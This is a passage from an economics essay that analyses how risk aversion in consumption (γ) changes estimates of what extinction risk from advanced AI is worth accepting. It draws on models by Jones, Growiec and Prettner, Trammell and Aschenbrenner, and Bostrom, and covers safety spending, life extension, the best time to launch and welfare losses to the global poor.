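If each of the four is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner assume that growth explodes only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. So in their model, people cannot both have the fastest growth and keep control.

They try values of γ from 0.7 to 2, discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent and growth under AI from 5 to 40 percent. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. The table shows the results for a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth. The last column is a recalculation using Jones's value of a life-year.

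| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If extinction is certain, how late it must come | Highest acceptable immediate risk if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | 20 years | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% |

Using its preferred γ of 1.5, the paper concludes that AI must be almost completely safe before anyone should develop it. Its conclusion is even stricter when risk accumulates over time. If the annual risk of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, it finds that people with a γ of 1.5 should never develop this kind of AI.

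Most of this caution comes from the value Growiec and Prettner place on life. They set utility at zero when consumption is just enough to survive on, and their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. A year of life is then worth 11 years of consumption with log utility, 430 years with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years with γ = 2. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, the last two figures come to $17 million and $1.9 billion. People's choices about dangerous jobs suggest far lower values. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth the usual 6 years of consumption only if the survival level is a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year.

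With v = 6, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about seven, compared with about 40,000 in the original results. Curvature still has a large effect, but it doesn't by itself explain a cutoff of a thousandth of a percent.

Jones's own figure is open to a milder version of the same objection, because he sets v at one income level and uses the formula to calculate it at others. Even at that income, the figure is uncertain. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff is 10 percent if v is 4 and 4.5 percent if v is 10. At other incomes, v depends heavily on γ. For someone who spends $400,000 a year, a year of life is worth 8.3 years of consumption with log utility and 69 years with γ = 2. Using an average also obscures the larger gains from growth for people on much lower incomes.

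Using a single γ is also a problem. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's willingness to shift consumption between years may not show how much extinction risk they would accept. Adopting a dangerous AI is a gamble, so evidence about gambles applies more directly to it than to a riskless delay. Someone who dislikes risk for its own sake could reasonably use a γ of 2 for the gamble and log utility for the delay.

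### Extinction and many separate deaths

Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this view would lower the cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that people who care about their descendants weigh their own death and human extinction differently. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of dying in any year, and humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out. A selfish person discounts next year's consumption by about 1.1 percent, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. If births replace deaths, someone who cares equally about every member of their family line discounts it by only about 0.1 percent,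 because the family can outlast any one member but can't survive extinction, however many children it has.

This supports treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths, at least for people who care about what happens after they die. The paradox in the title is that people who come to think extinction is more likely become more impatient, since the future is less likely to arrive, and may then invest less in preventing extinction.

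### People who are not yet born

Jones's second model includes future generations but discounts their welfare. At 2 percent a year, welfare a century from now has about 14 percent of the weight of the same welfare today, and after two centuries the weight is below 2 percent. A planner who thinks these weights are far too low should use a lower discount rate.

How a lower discount rate changes the cutoff depends on γ. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent reduces the cutoff from 7.1 percent to 0.7 percent. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the utility ceiling anyway, so they gain little from AI, which puts their existence at risk. With log utility, a lower discount rate can raise the cutoff. In Growiec and Prettner's results for 30 percent growth, lowering the rate from 5 percent to 0.2 percent raises the cutoff from 34 to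 88 percent, because the gap between consumption with and without faster growth keeps widening. But growth of 30 percent a year would multiply consumption by about 10²⁶ in two centuries, so this result deserves little weight.

In these models, greater patience strengthens the case for delay at every γ. With AI growth of 10 percent, cutting the discount rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay from about 0.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent with log utility, and from 0.19 percent to 0.01 percent with γ = 2. This is because one year's gain is tiny compared with a long future, whether or not utility has a ceiling. People who care about distant generations can therefore agree that it is worth waiting to make AI safer, even if they disagree about whether AI is worth the risk of extinction.

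That conclusion assumes that waiting is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object in *Existential Risk and Growth* that many models of this trade treat a world without further progress as safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress may lower the total risk by producing better protection sooner or by making people rich enough to want to pay for it.

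## Why richer societies pay more for safety

A high γ makes people cautious about dangerous AI, but it can also be a reason for faster growth. If people pay for safety only once they are rich, slower growth also delays the spending that would make them safer.

### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asks when a society should stop looking for new ideas if the next one might be deadly. In his simplest model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises its consumption by a fraction g, but with probability π it kills the generation instead. The gamble is worthwhile if

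g > π/(1 − π) × v(c)

where v(c) is the value of life relative to consumption, the same ratio that decides how long to run a dangerous AI in Jones's later model.

Suppose an idea would raise consumption by 2 percent. If v is 6 today, people should accept at most about a 1 in 300 risk of death for it. With γ = 2, people ten times richer should accept only 1 in 3,500, and people a hundred times richer only 1 in 36,000. With log utility (γ = 1), the limits for these two groups are 1 in 420 and 1 in 540. So a society that keeps facing the same gamble eventually stops doing research if γ is 1 or more, but may continue forever if γ is below 1.

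Research can also save lives, so Jones adds a second sector that makes safety goods, such as medicines, airbags and pollution scrubbers. As safety improves, fewer deaths remain to prevent, but each life is worth more relative to consumption. Suppose 1 percent more safety goods lowers the death rate by b percent. If γ is greater than 1 + b, the value of life rises fast enough to outweigh the fall in preventable deaths, and nearly all workers and scientists eventually move into the safety sector. Consumption keeps growing, but more slowly than it could, perhaps at 1 percent a year instead of 4.

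In a draft of the same paper, Jones (2013) puts b between 0.1 and 0.3, so a γ of about 1.3 would be enough. Jones also shows there that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007. Two studies of the value of life over time find that it rises about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of about 2, but a meta-analysis finds that it rises more slowly than income. The health figures are only loosely relevant to extinction because people who buy medicine protect themselves, whereas money spent on preventing a global catastrophe mostly protects others. People may therefore spend too little on preventing one, however rich they are.

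### Getting through the danger sooner

In the roulette model, a society that stops doing research is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start instead from a world that already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. If the yearly risk of extinction depends on the level of technology, stopping research keeps that risk constant. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 5,000.

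Faster progress means fewer years at each level of technology. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent throughout a dangerous stage, getting through it in 25 years instead of 50 cuts the total risk from about 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Faster progress can lower the total risk even if the yearly risk rises at first, because people would have had to pass through the riskier years anyway. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924, which might lower the yearly risk but would force people to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

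The argument works only if technology eventually makes the world much safer. Otherwise a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed. In the December 2024 version of their paper, they use diminishing marginal utility to explain why the risk might fall. Consumption C and the yearly extinction risk δ are

C = A × x

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the most that technology allows people to consume, x is the share they actually consume, and k is a constant. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the risk if x stays the same. But doubling A halves the risk if people keep their consumption constant and put all the gains into safety.

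A planner chooses x. While people are poor, giving up consumption hurts too much, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the planner gives up consumption until a further sacrifice would cost as much utility as it saves. At that point

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × W

where W is the value of humanity's future, in units of utility. If γ is above 1, W has a ceiling. Once W is close to it, each doubling of consumption halves the risk that the planner accepts if γ = 2. With γ = 1.5, halving the risk takes a fourfold rise in consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists describe for pollution.

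In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1), the yearly risk keeps falling, but so slowly that the sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit. With a lower γ, the yearly risk levels off above zero.

In their example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year. The risk rises to nearly 0.2 percent a year in about 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. Most of the danger comes after the peak, because the decline is very slow. A sudden jump forward by ten years of technological progress would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year halt to all progress would lower it by about 0.07 points.

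### When the danger comes from each advance

Some risks come from making a discovery rather than from living with it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, which stands for an invention that destroys civilisation. Drawing faster brings the black ball sooner but does not make it more likely. If ten experiments each carry a 0.1 percent risk, the total risk is about 1 percent whether people run them over one year or ten. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the experiments safer or choose not to run some of them.

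Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. With ζ = 1, as in the urn, speed doesn't change the total risk. With ζ = 2, going twice as fast makes each year four times as dangerous but halves the number of years, so the total risk doubles.

Safety policy can change this result, because a planner who sees more danger spends more on protection. If society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as

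ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2, the limit on ζ is 3 if γ = 2 but only 2 if γ = 3. A higher γ weakens the case for speed here because each further cut in consumption hurts more, so the planner responds less to the extra danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula suits some protections better than others. For example, monitoring wastewater for new viruses covers every experiment at once, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

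When both kinds of risk are included, the December 2025 version concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is ["typically positive and may easily be high"](#). It is positive because, as progress slows towards zero, people spend ever longer exposed to existing dangers. Below the safest rate, faster progress both raises consumption and lowers total risk.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, goes too far when it concludes that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". Growth can be positive and still be much slower than AI might make possible, for example 2 percent a year instead of 30. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

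In Gan's scenario, whether a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on what people do with the extra time. One rule reserves most of a lab's computing power for customers and safety research, which delays the final milestone by a year. If the safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating each dangerous model. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works, it lowers the chance by 15 to 71 percentage points.

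### Poor policy and uneven progress

The case for speed assumes that someone makes sensible choices about safety and that progress speeds up protective and dangerous technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which neither is true. Protection improves on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. Humanity has about a 14 percent chance of surviving if the dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, and no chance if it grows with time to the power of 1.5.

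AI could be a case like this. In *Existential risk and economic growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, Wei Dai argues that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth gives it more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the same discussion that unsafe AI benefits more than safe AI from extra computing power and from many people working in parallel. If either is right, the better policy is to slow the dangerous work and speed up the protective work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even a few years of this policy could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

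Competition is another reason to doubt that policy will be sensible. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab expects the others to race whatever it does, and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it races too. Greater wealth does not remove that incentive unless governments or the labs find a way to bind all the labs at once.

### How much to spend on AI safety

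Jones (2025) estimates what a sensible policy would cost in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The usual value placed on an average American's remaining life, $10 million, equals about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

In his baseline, AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

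Jones then ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of values for the other uncertain inputs except γ. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in about a third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These shares look too high on Jones's numbers. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but a fall in risk of 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The formula seems to count only one of the ten years of spending. If it counted all ten, the best level of spending against a 1 percent risk would be zero, and most of the simulations would also give zero. But surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 and 10 percent, which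 would justify spending 8.3 and 15.8 percent of GDP a year, respectively. The case for very large spending therefore depends on taking those surveys seriously or on safety work being more effective than Jones assumes.

The choice of γ has little effect on spending at today's income, because Jones sets the value of a life separately. In his original formula, a γ of 1 would raise the baseline share from 15.8 to about 18 percent, and a γ of 3 would lower it to about 14 percent. But γ matters much more as people get richer. With γ = 2 and a life-year worth six years of consumption today, a tenfold rise in consumption makes life 11.5 times as valuable relative to consumption. With all ten years counted, people that rich should spend about 17 percent of their income against the same 1 percent risk, whereas with log utility they should still spend nothing.

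### What this adds to the cost of waiting

Jones's numbers give a threshold of extinction risk above which people should wait a year, assuming that the year itself is safe. Suppose instead that the world without AI faces a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that abundance would end this risk by making people willing to pay for protection. The threshold then rises by 0.1 percentage points at every γ, as the table shows for infinite consumption.

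| γ | Risk that justifies a year's wait if waiting is safe | If waiting carries a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 0.15% | 0.25% |

The extra danger matters much more when γ is high than when it is close to 1, where the lost consumption is far larger by comparison. With γ = 2, the year of extra danger is as bad as losing about 0.35 years of today's consumption, on top of the 0.99 years lost by postponing a hundredfold increase in consumption.

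So a high γ reduces the direct welfare loss from waiting, but it can add an indirect loss if the wealth that people are waiting for would have bought safety. The 0.35 years is probably near the top of the range for a 0.1 percent risk, since it assumes that abundance ends the danger at once. A pause limited to the most capable AI models would also not delay vaccines, ordinary growth or most other sources of protection. If the pause lowers the extinction risk from AI itself by more than 0.1 percentage points, it makes people safer overall.

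## When abundance also means longer lives

If AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes, people who wait for it lose some years of life and some income. A high γ shrinks the welfare loss from postponed consumption but does little to reduce the loss from postponed medicine.

### Why extra years keep their value

The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones explained the difference in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007). People can use extra money to consume more each year or to buy health care and live for more years. Extra consumption within a year brings diminishing returns, but an extra year doesn't, because the person gets another full year of meals, friends and holidays. As people get richer, they should therefore spend a growing share of their income on health.

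In Jones's later model of AI, the value of extra consumption falls quickly relative to the value of extra life as people get richer. With γ = 2, doubling an average American's consumption for a year adds 0.5 units of utility, while an extra year of life adds 6. For someone a hundred times richer, doubling consumption for a year adds 0.005 units, while an extra year of life adds 6.99.

Hall and Jones projected that the best share of American spending to devote to health would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century, compared with an actual share of about 15 percent in 2000. The projection assumes that spending more on medicine can keep lengthening lives.

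### Years of life lost to a one-year delay

If a life-extending treatment arrives a year late, the people who die during that year lose all the time it would have given them. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without the treatment and m₁ the rate with it. Life expectancy with the treatment is 1/m₁, so each year of delay costs the average person about

(m₀ − m₁) / m₁

years of life. With pure time preference ρ, the divisor becomes m₁ + ρ. The table applies this to life expectancies that Bostrom and Jones use, and assumes that death rates do not change with age.

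| Remaining life expectancy without AI | With AI | Loss from a year's delay, no time preference | Loss at 3% time preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 60 years | 180 days | 63 days |
| 100 years | 200 years | 1 year | 51 days |
| 40 years | 1,400 years | 34 years | 281 days |

If γ = 2, delaying a hundredfold rise in consumption by a year is as bad as losing 60 days of life, compared with 280 days under log utility. With γ = 2, the lost years of life therefore matter more than the lost consumption in five of the six cases. They matter about 200 times as much in the most extreme case, which counts a year of life in the distant future as much as next year.

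### What if AI halves the death rate?

Jones's risk cutoffs for 10 percent growth rise sharply if AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The third column below shows the results of his formula for a case he does not report, in which lives get longer but growth stays at 2 percent.

| γ | Risk cutoff, faster growth only | Longer lives only | Both |
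|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

The highest extinction risk worth accepting for longer lives barely depends on γ. Halving the death rate lowers the planner's discount rate, which includes the chance of dying, from 2 to 1.5 percent a year. That makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more, which justifies a risk of about one in four whatever the value of γ. Jones explains that longer life, unlike consumption, is "in the same units" as extinction risk.

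A much smaller risk justifies waiting a year if the wait would make AI completely safe. The risk needs to be only 1.1 percent with γ = 1.01, 0.64 percent with γ = 2 and 0.58 percent with γ = 3. Without the longer lives, the last two figures were 0.19 and 0.11 percent. Better medicine therefore makes the welfare loss from waiting several times as large when γ is high, but it doesn't come close to justifying a 29 percent risk that people could remove by waiting.

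Caring more about the future lowers the cutoff if AI raises only consumption, but raises it if AI also lengthens lives. Jones lowers the discount rate, before counting deaths, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. Including deaths, the discount rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with AI that halves the death rate, so the future is worth about 11 times as much in the second case.

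That result depends heavily on the choice of −0.45 percent. A rate of zero would give a cutoff of 52 percent. Jones also holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and he counts the additional people as a benefit. In a simpler example, he fixes the number of births each year and doubles everyone's lifespan. The population then doubles once and stops growing, and a planner who doesn't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. That 50 percent is a more believable estimate of what doubling lifespans is worth to someone who cares about distant generations.

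### The best launch date for people alive today

Bostrom's model covers only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. If superintelligent AI goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

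(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure also assumes that distant years count as much as near ones. With a 3 percent annual time preference, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 33 discounted years and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44 percent.

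People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if they launch now, and r the rate at which it falls. With no time preference, the best moment to launch is when

p × r = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the yearly fall in risk, and the right side is close to the chance that someone dies during the year but would have been saved by a launch. If the left side is larger, waiting is better. The table gives the best waiting times in Bostrom's results for several starting points.

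| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | No time preference | 3% time preference | 3%, life twice as good | 3%, life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | none |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |

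Waits are longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, people soon have most of the safety they can get.

Bostrom finds that a better quality of life brings the best date forward only up to a point. With a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, making life ten times better shortens the wait from 11.3 to 4.1 years, but making it infinitely better shortens the wait only to 3.6 years.

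Higher consumption alone moves the date even less. On Jones's numbers, a hundredfold rise in consumption makes a year of life about 17 percent better with γ = 2 and 77 percent better with log utility. With those gains, Bostrom's formula gives waits of 9.8 and 7.2 years, respectively, in the same case. The choice of γ changes the wait by more than two years, but the pace of safety research changes it much more.

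But safety may not improve at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a dangerous system, because they can then test that system and use it to help with safety work. In one scenario, the system is ready now and the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for the next year and at 5 percent for the five years after that. The best pause in that case is 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent. His advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" favours a short pause just before launch over a slowdown now.

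### Curvature over years of life

People may value a second century of life less than the first. Bostrom allows for this by applying a CRRA function to the whole of a person's future, measured in quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year by how good it is. He also calls this function's curvature γ, but here γ describes how the value of extra years falls as a life gets longer, while the γ for consumption describes how the value of extra dollars falls as a person gets richer.

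His central value is 0.26, based on studies in health economics that ask people to choose between lives of different lengths. With that curvature, doubling the length of a life makes it 1.67 times as good. Someone offered a gamble between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately should accept only if the chance of doubling it is above 60 percent.

Putting the consumption figure of 2 into this function would be a serious mistake. With any curvature of 1 or more, the function makes dying today infinitely bad, so no gain could justify even a tiny risk of immediate death, such as the risk of crossing a road to buy lunch.

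The next table shows how the best wait changes as curvature rises through Bostrom's low, central and high values. It assumes a 3 percent rate of time preference and that life is twice as good after launch.

| Curvature over life-years | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 6.7 years |
| 0.15 | 2 months | 1 year | 7.7 years |
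| 0.26 | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 0.35 | 1.9 years | 7.1 years | 9.0 years |

Diminishing returns to life therefore favour waiting longer, though usually by only a few years. In the last column, people with the central value would launch when the remaining risk was still 21 percent. The studies behind these values concern lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about how people would value centuries of life.

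### The old, the sick and the worst-off

An average of 40 remaining years covers people with very different life expectancies. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, with no time preference or curvature, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. A seriously ill person of any age is in much the same position as someone with 10 years left.

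People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, partly because poor people tend to die sooner.

Bostrom considers an opposing view that people reach satiation in years of life at about 70, so that further years add almost nothing. If this were true, a 30-year-old who already expected to reach 70 would gain little from a longer life and could lose 40 good years in a failed launch. Bostrom thinks the view is plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to prevent. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to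 go on living, but it can't show whether anyone would want to live for 1,400 years.

### Who counts, and who has agreed

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis counts only people alive today and considers little besides their own well-being. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for others, and argues that old people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels young people's wish to save their grandparents. But Haggstrom points out that this argument is still only about people who are already alive.

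Even a modest concern for future generations would considerably change the best launch date. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and people have no time preference, existing people maximise their life expectancy by launching after 9.4 years. Their life expectancy is then about 910 years, and the risk is 19 percent. Waiting about ten years longer would cut their life expectancy by a tenth and lower the risk to 6 percent.

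Haggstrom also complains that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A calculation of life expectancy can't replace that agreement, especially since the old and the young have such different interests in when superintelligence is built.

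Other critics focus on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, so launching is better under the simple model, although almost everyone would regard it as mass murder. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone gives the same average, but anyone who cares about the future would consider it even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

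Bostrom replies that the 97 percent figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he does not call such a risk acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a risky technology go ahead, and that the version with certain deaths would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. The first point is fair, and the paper warns that its models do not by themselves support any policy. But the more elaborate models also treat a chance of extinction as equivalent to the same expected share of people dying separately. Their launch dates reflect only the self-interest of people now alive, and a government would have to consider much more.

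### Medicine that need not wait

The models also assume that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom expects medical gains from AI just short of superintelligence to arrive slowly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Superintelligence might design better treatments and speed up the trials, but observing how a therapy affects ageing and supplying it to everyone would still take time.

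A lag between the launch and the arrival of treatments weakens the case for haste if people discount the future. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year, time preference is 3 percent, and life after launch is longer but no better than before. Launching at once is best if the initial risk is below 15 percent. A ten-year lag would lower that threshold to 11 percent. With no time preference, the lag would hardly change the threshold, because a decade is short compared with 1,400 years.

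Medical progress could also come from specialised AI, ordinary research, or systems too weak to threaten humanity. Bostrom models an extreme version in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level before the launch. In the scenario with rapid early safety progress and a 50 percent initial risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent time preference, and to about 15 years at 1.5 percent. He notes that people could sensibly wait longer once such treatments were foreseeable.

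Critics object that he never estimates how likely this is, even though it could greatly change his conclusions. He thinks that if death rates change a lot around that time, they are more likely to rise, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled instead, the best pause in the same scenario would stay at 1.3 years for a 50 percent risk and fall to about seven months for a 20 percent risk.

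The years of life lost to a pause therefore depend on which systems it covers. If a pause stopped the most capable models but left medical AI running, it would delay only the treatments that needed those models. If other medicine had already doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, the average person would lose 16 years, instead of 34, for each year of delay in raising it to 1,400 years. With a 3 percent rate of time preference, the loss would be 137 days instead of 281.

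## Counting the global poor

Most of the estimates so far are for a household that spends $40,000 a year, about the US average. The world's poorest people live on a small fraction of that, and an extra dollar helps them far more. If abundance would reach them too, they may bear most of the welfare cost of delay, even though they are a small minority.

### A tenth of the people and most of the loss

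Suppose that 10 percent of people consume $2,000 a year, the other 90 percent consume $40,000, and AI would lift everyone to $4 million. If $40,000 counts as 1, the two groups start at 0.05 and 1 and both end at 100. With γ = 2, utility is a constant minus 1/c. A year's delay then costs a poor person 1/0.05 − 1/100, or 19.99, and costs anyone else 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. The average loss per person is

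0.1 × 19.99 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 2.89

The unit is a year of the $40,000 household's consumption. The last column of the table gives the loss for a single consumer with the whole population's average consumption, $36,200.

| γ | Loss to a poor person | Loss to anyone else | Average loss | Share borne by the poor | Loss to a single average consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.60 | 4.61 | 4.90 | 15% | 4.71 |
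| 1.5 | 8.74 | 1.80 | 2.49 | 35% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 19.99 | 0.99 | 2.89 | 69% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.50 | 20.4 | 98% | 0.61 |

With log utility, using an average consumer causes little error. It understates the loss by more than 60 percent when γ = 2 and by 97 percent when γ = 3.

For the $40,000 household, higher curvature always reduces the loss. For the whole population, the loss falls to about 2.4 years as γ rises from 1 to 1.65, then increases as γ rises further. Higher curvature lowers the value of dollars above $40,000 but raises the value of dollars below that level, and the poor would gain many of those. An argument that delay does little harm because γ is high must therefore also account for the people who are still poor.

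These figures depend on comparing utility between people. With γ = 2, the poor lose the equivalent of almost exactly one year of their own consumption, much the same as everyone else. Measured in utility, their loss is 20 times as large because each of their dollars counts 400 times as much. Governments that give extra weight to poorer people's gains make the same kind of comparison, though usually with a γ well below 2.

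### The poorest tenth in 2026

The real world is worse than the example. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, and 3.7 billion live on less than $8.30. (These are 2021 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries.) The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* puts the average consumption of people below the $3.00 line at $1.95 a day, or about $710 a year. The average for everyone in the world is $22 a day, or about $8,000 a year.

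The next table shows how much welfare people at these levels would lose from a year's delay if AI would raise each of them to $4 million a year. The unit is again a year of the $40,000 household's consumption.

| Consumption today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.95 a day (average for the extreme poor) | 8.6 | 56 | 1,580 |
| $22 a day (world average) | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12 |
| $110 a day ($40,000 a year) | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

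With γ = 2, even the world's average consumer loses five times as much as the average American. The figure of 1,580 should not be taken literally, because it amounts to $63 million for one person's year of waiting and no study of γ has tested the formula over such a wide range.

Ordinary growth is no longer reducing extreme poverty much. The World Bank (2026) estimates that the share of people in extreme poverty will fall from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2026. The share is below 5 percent everywhere except Sub-Saharan Africa and the region from North Africa to Pakistan. The World Bank expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than now unless growth per person picks up.

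Consumption per person has risen by about 70 percent worldwide since 1990, but by only 10 percent among the extreme poor. That comparison understates how much growth has helped the poor. Anyone who rises above $3.00 a day leaves the group, so its average could never have risen much. More than a billion people have left the group, but its average consumption has fallen over the past decade, and those who remain live mostly in places with little growth.

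### If the poor gain little

If AI is delayed, the poor lose only what it would have given them. The table varies the outcome for the poorest tenth in the two-group example, while everyone else still goes from $40,000 to $4 million.

| Change in the consumption of the poor | Average loss, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to $4 million | 4.90 | 2.89 | 20.4 |
| Doubles | 4.21 | 1.89 | 15.4 |
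| Rises by 10% | 4.15 | 1.07 | 3.9 |
| No change | 4.14 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Falls by 25% | 4.12 | 0.22 | −15.1 |

Delay does a lot of harm even if the poor would get only a tiny part of the abundance. With γ = 2, doubling the consumption of a tenth of the population does more good than multiplying everyone else's by 100. Small losses to the poor can also outweigh enormous gains to others. The last row uses a case from *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), in which AI raises total consumption by half but halves ordinary households' share of it, leaving them 25 percent worse off. Chen chose the numbers for illustration, and his households own stocks. If the poorest tenth suffered the same 25 percent loss, a year's delay would be a large benefit with γ = 3.

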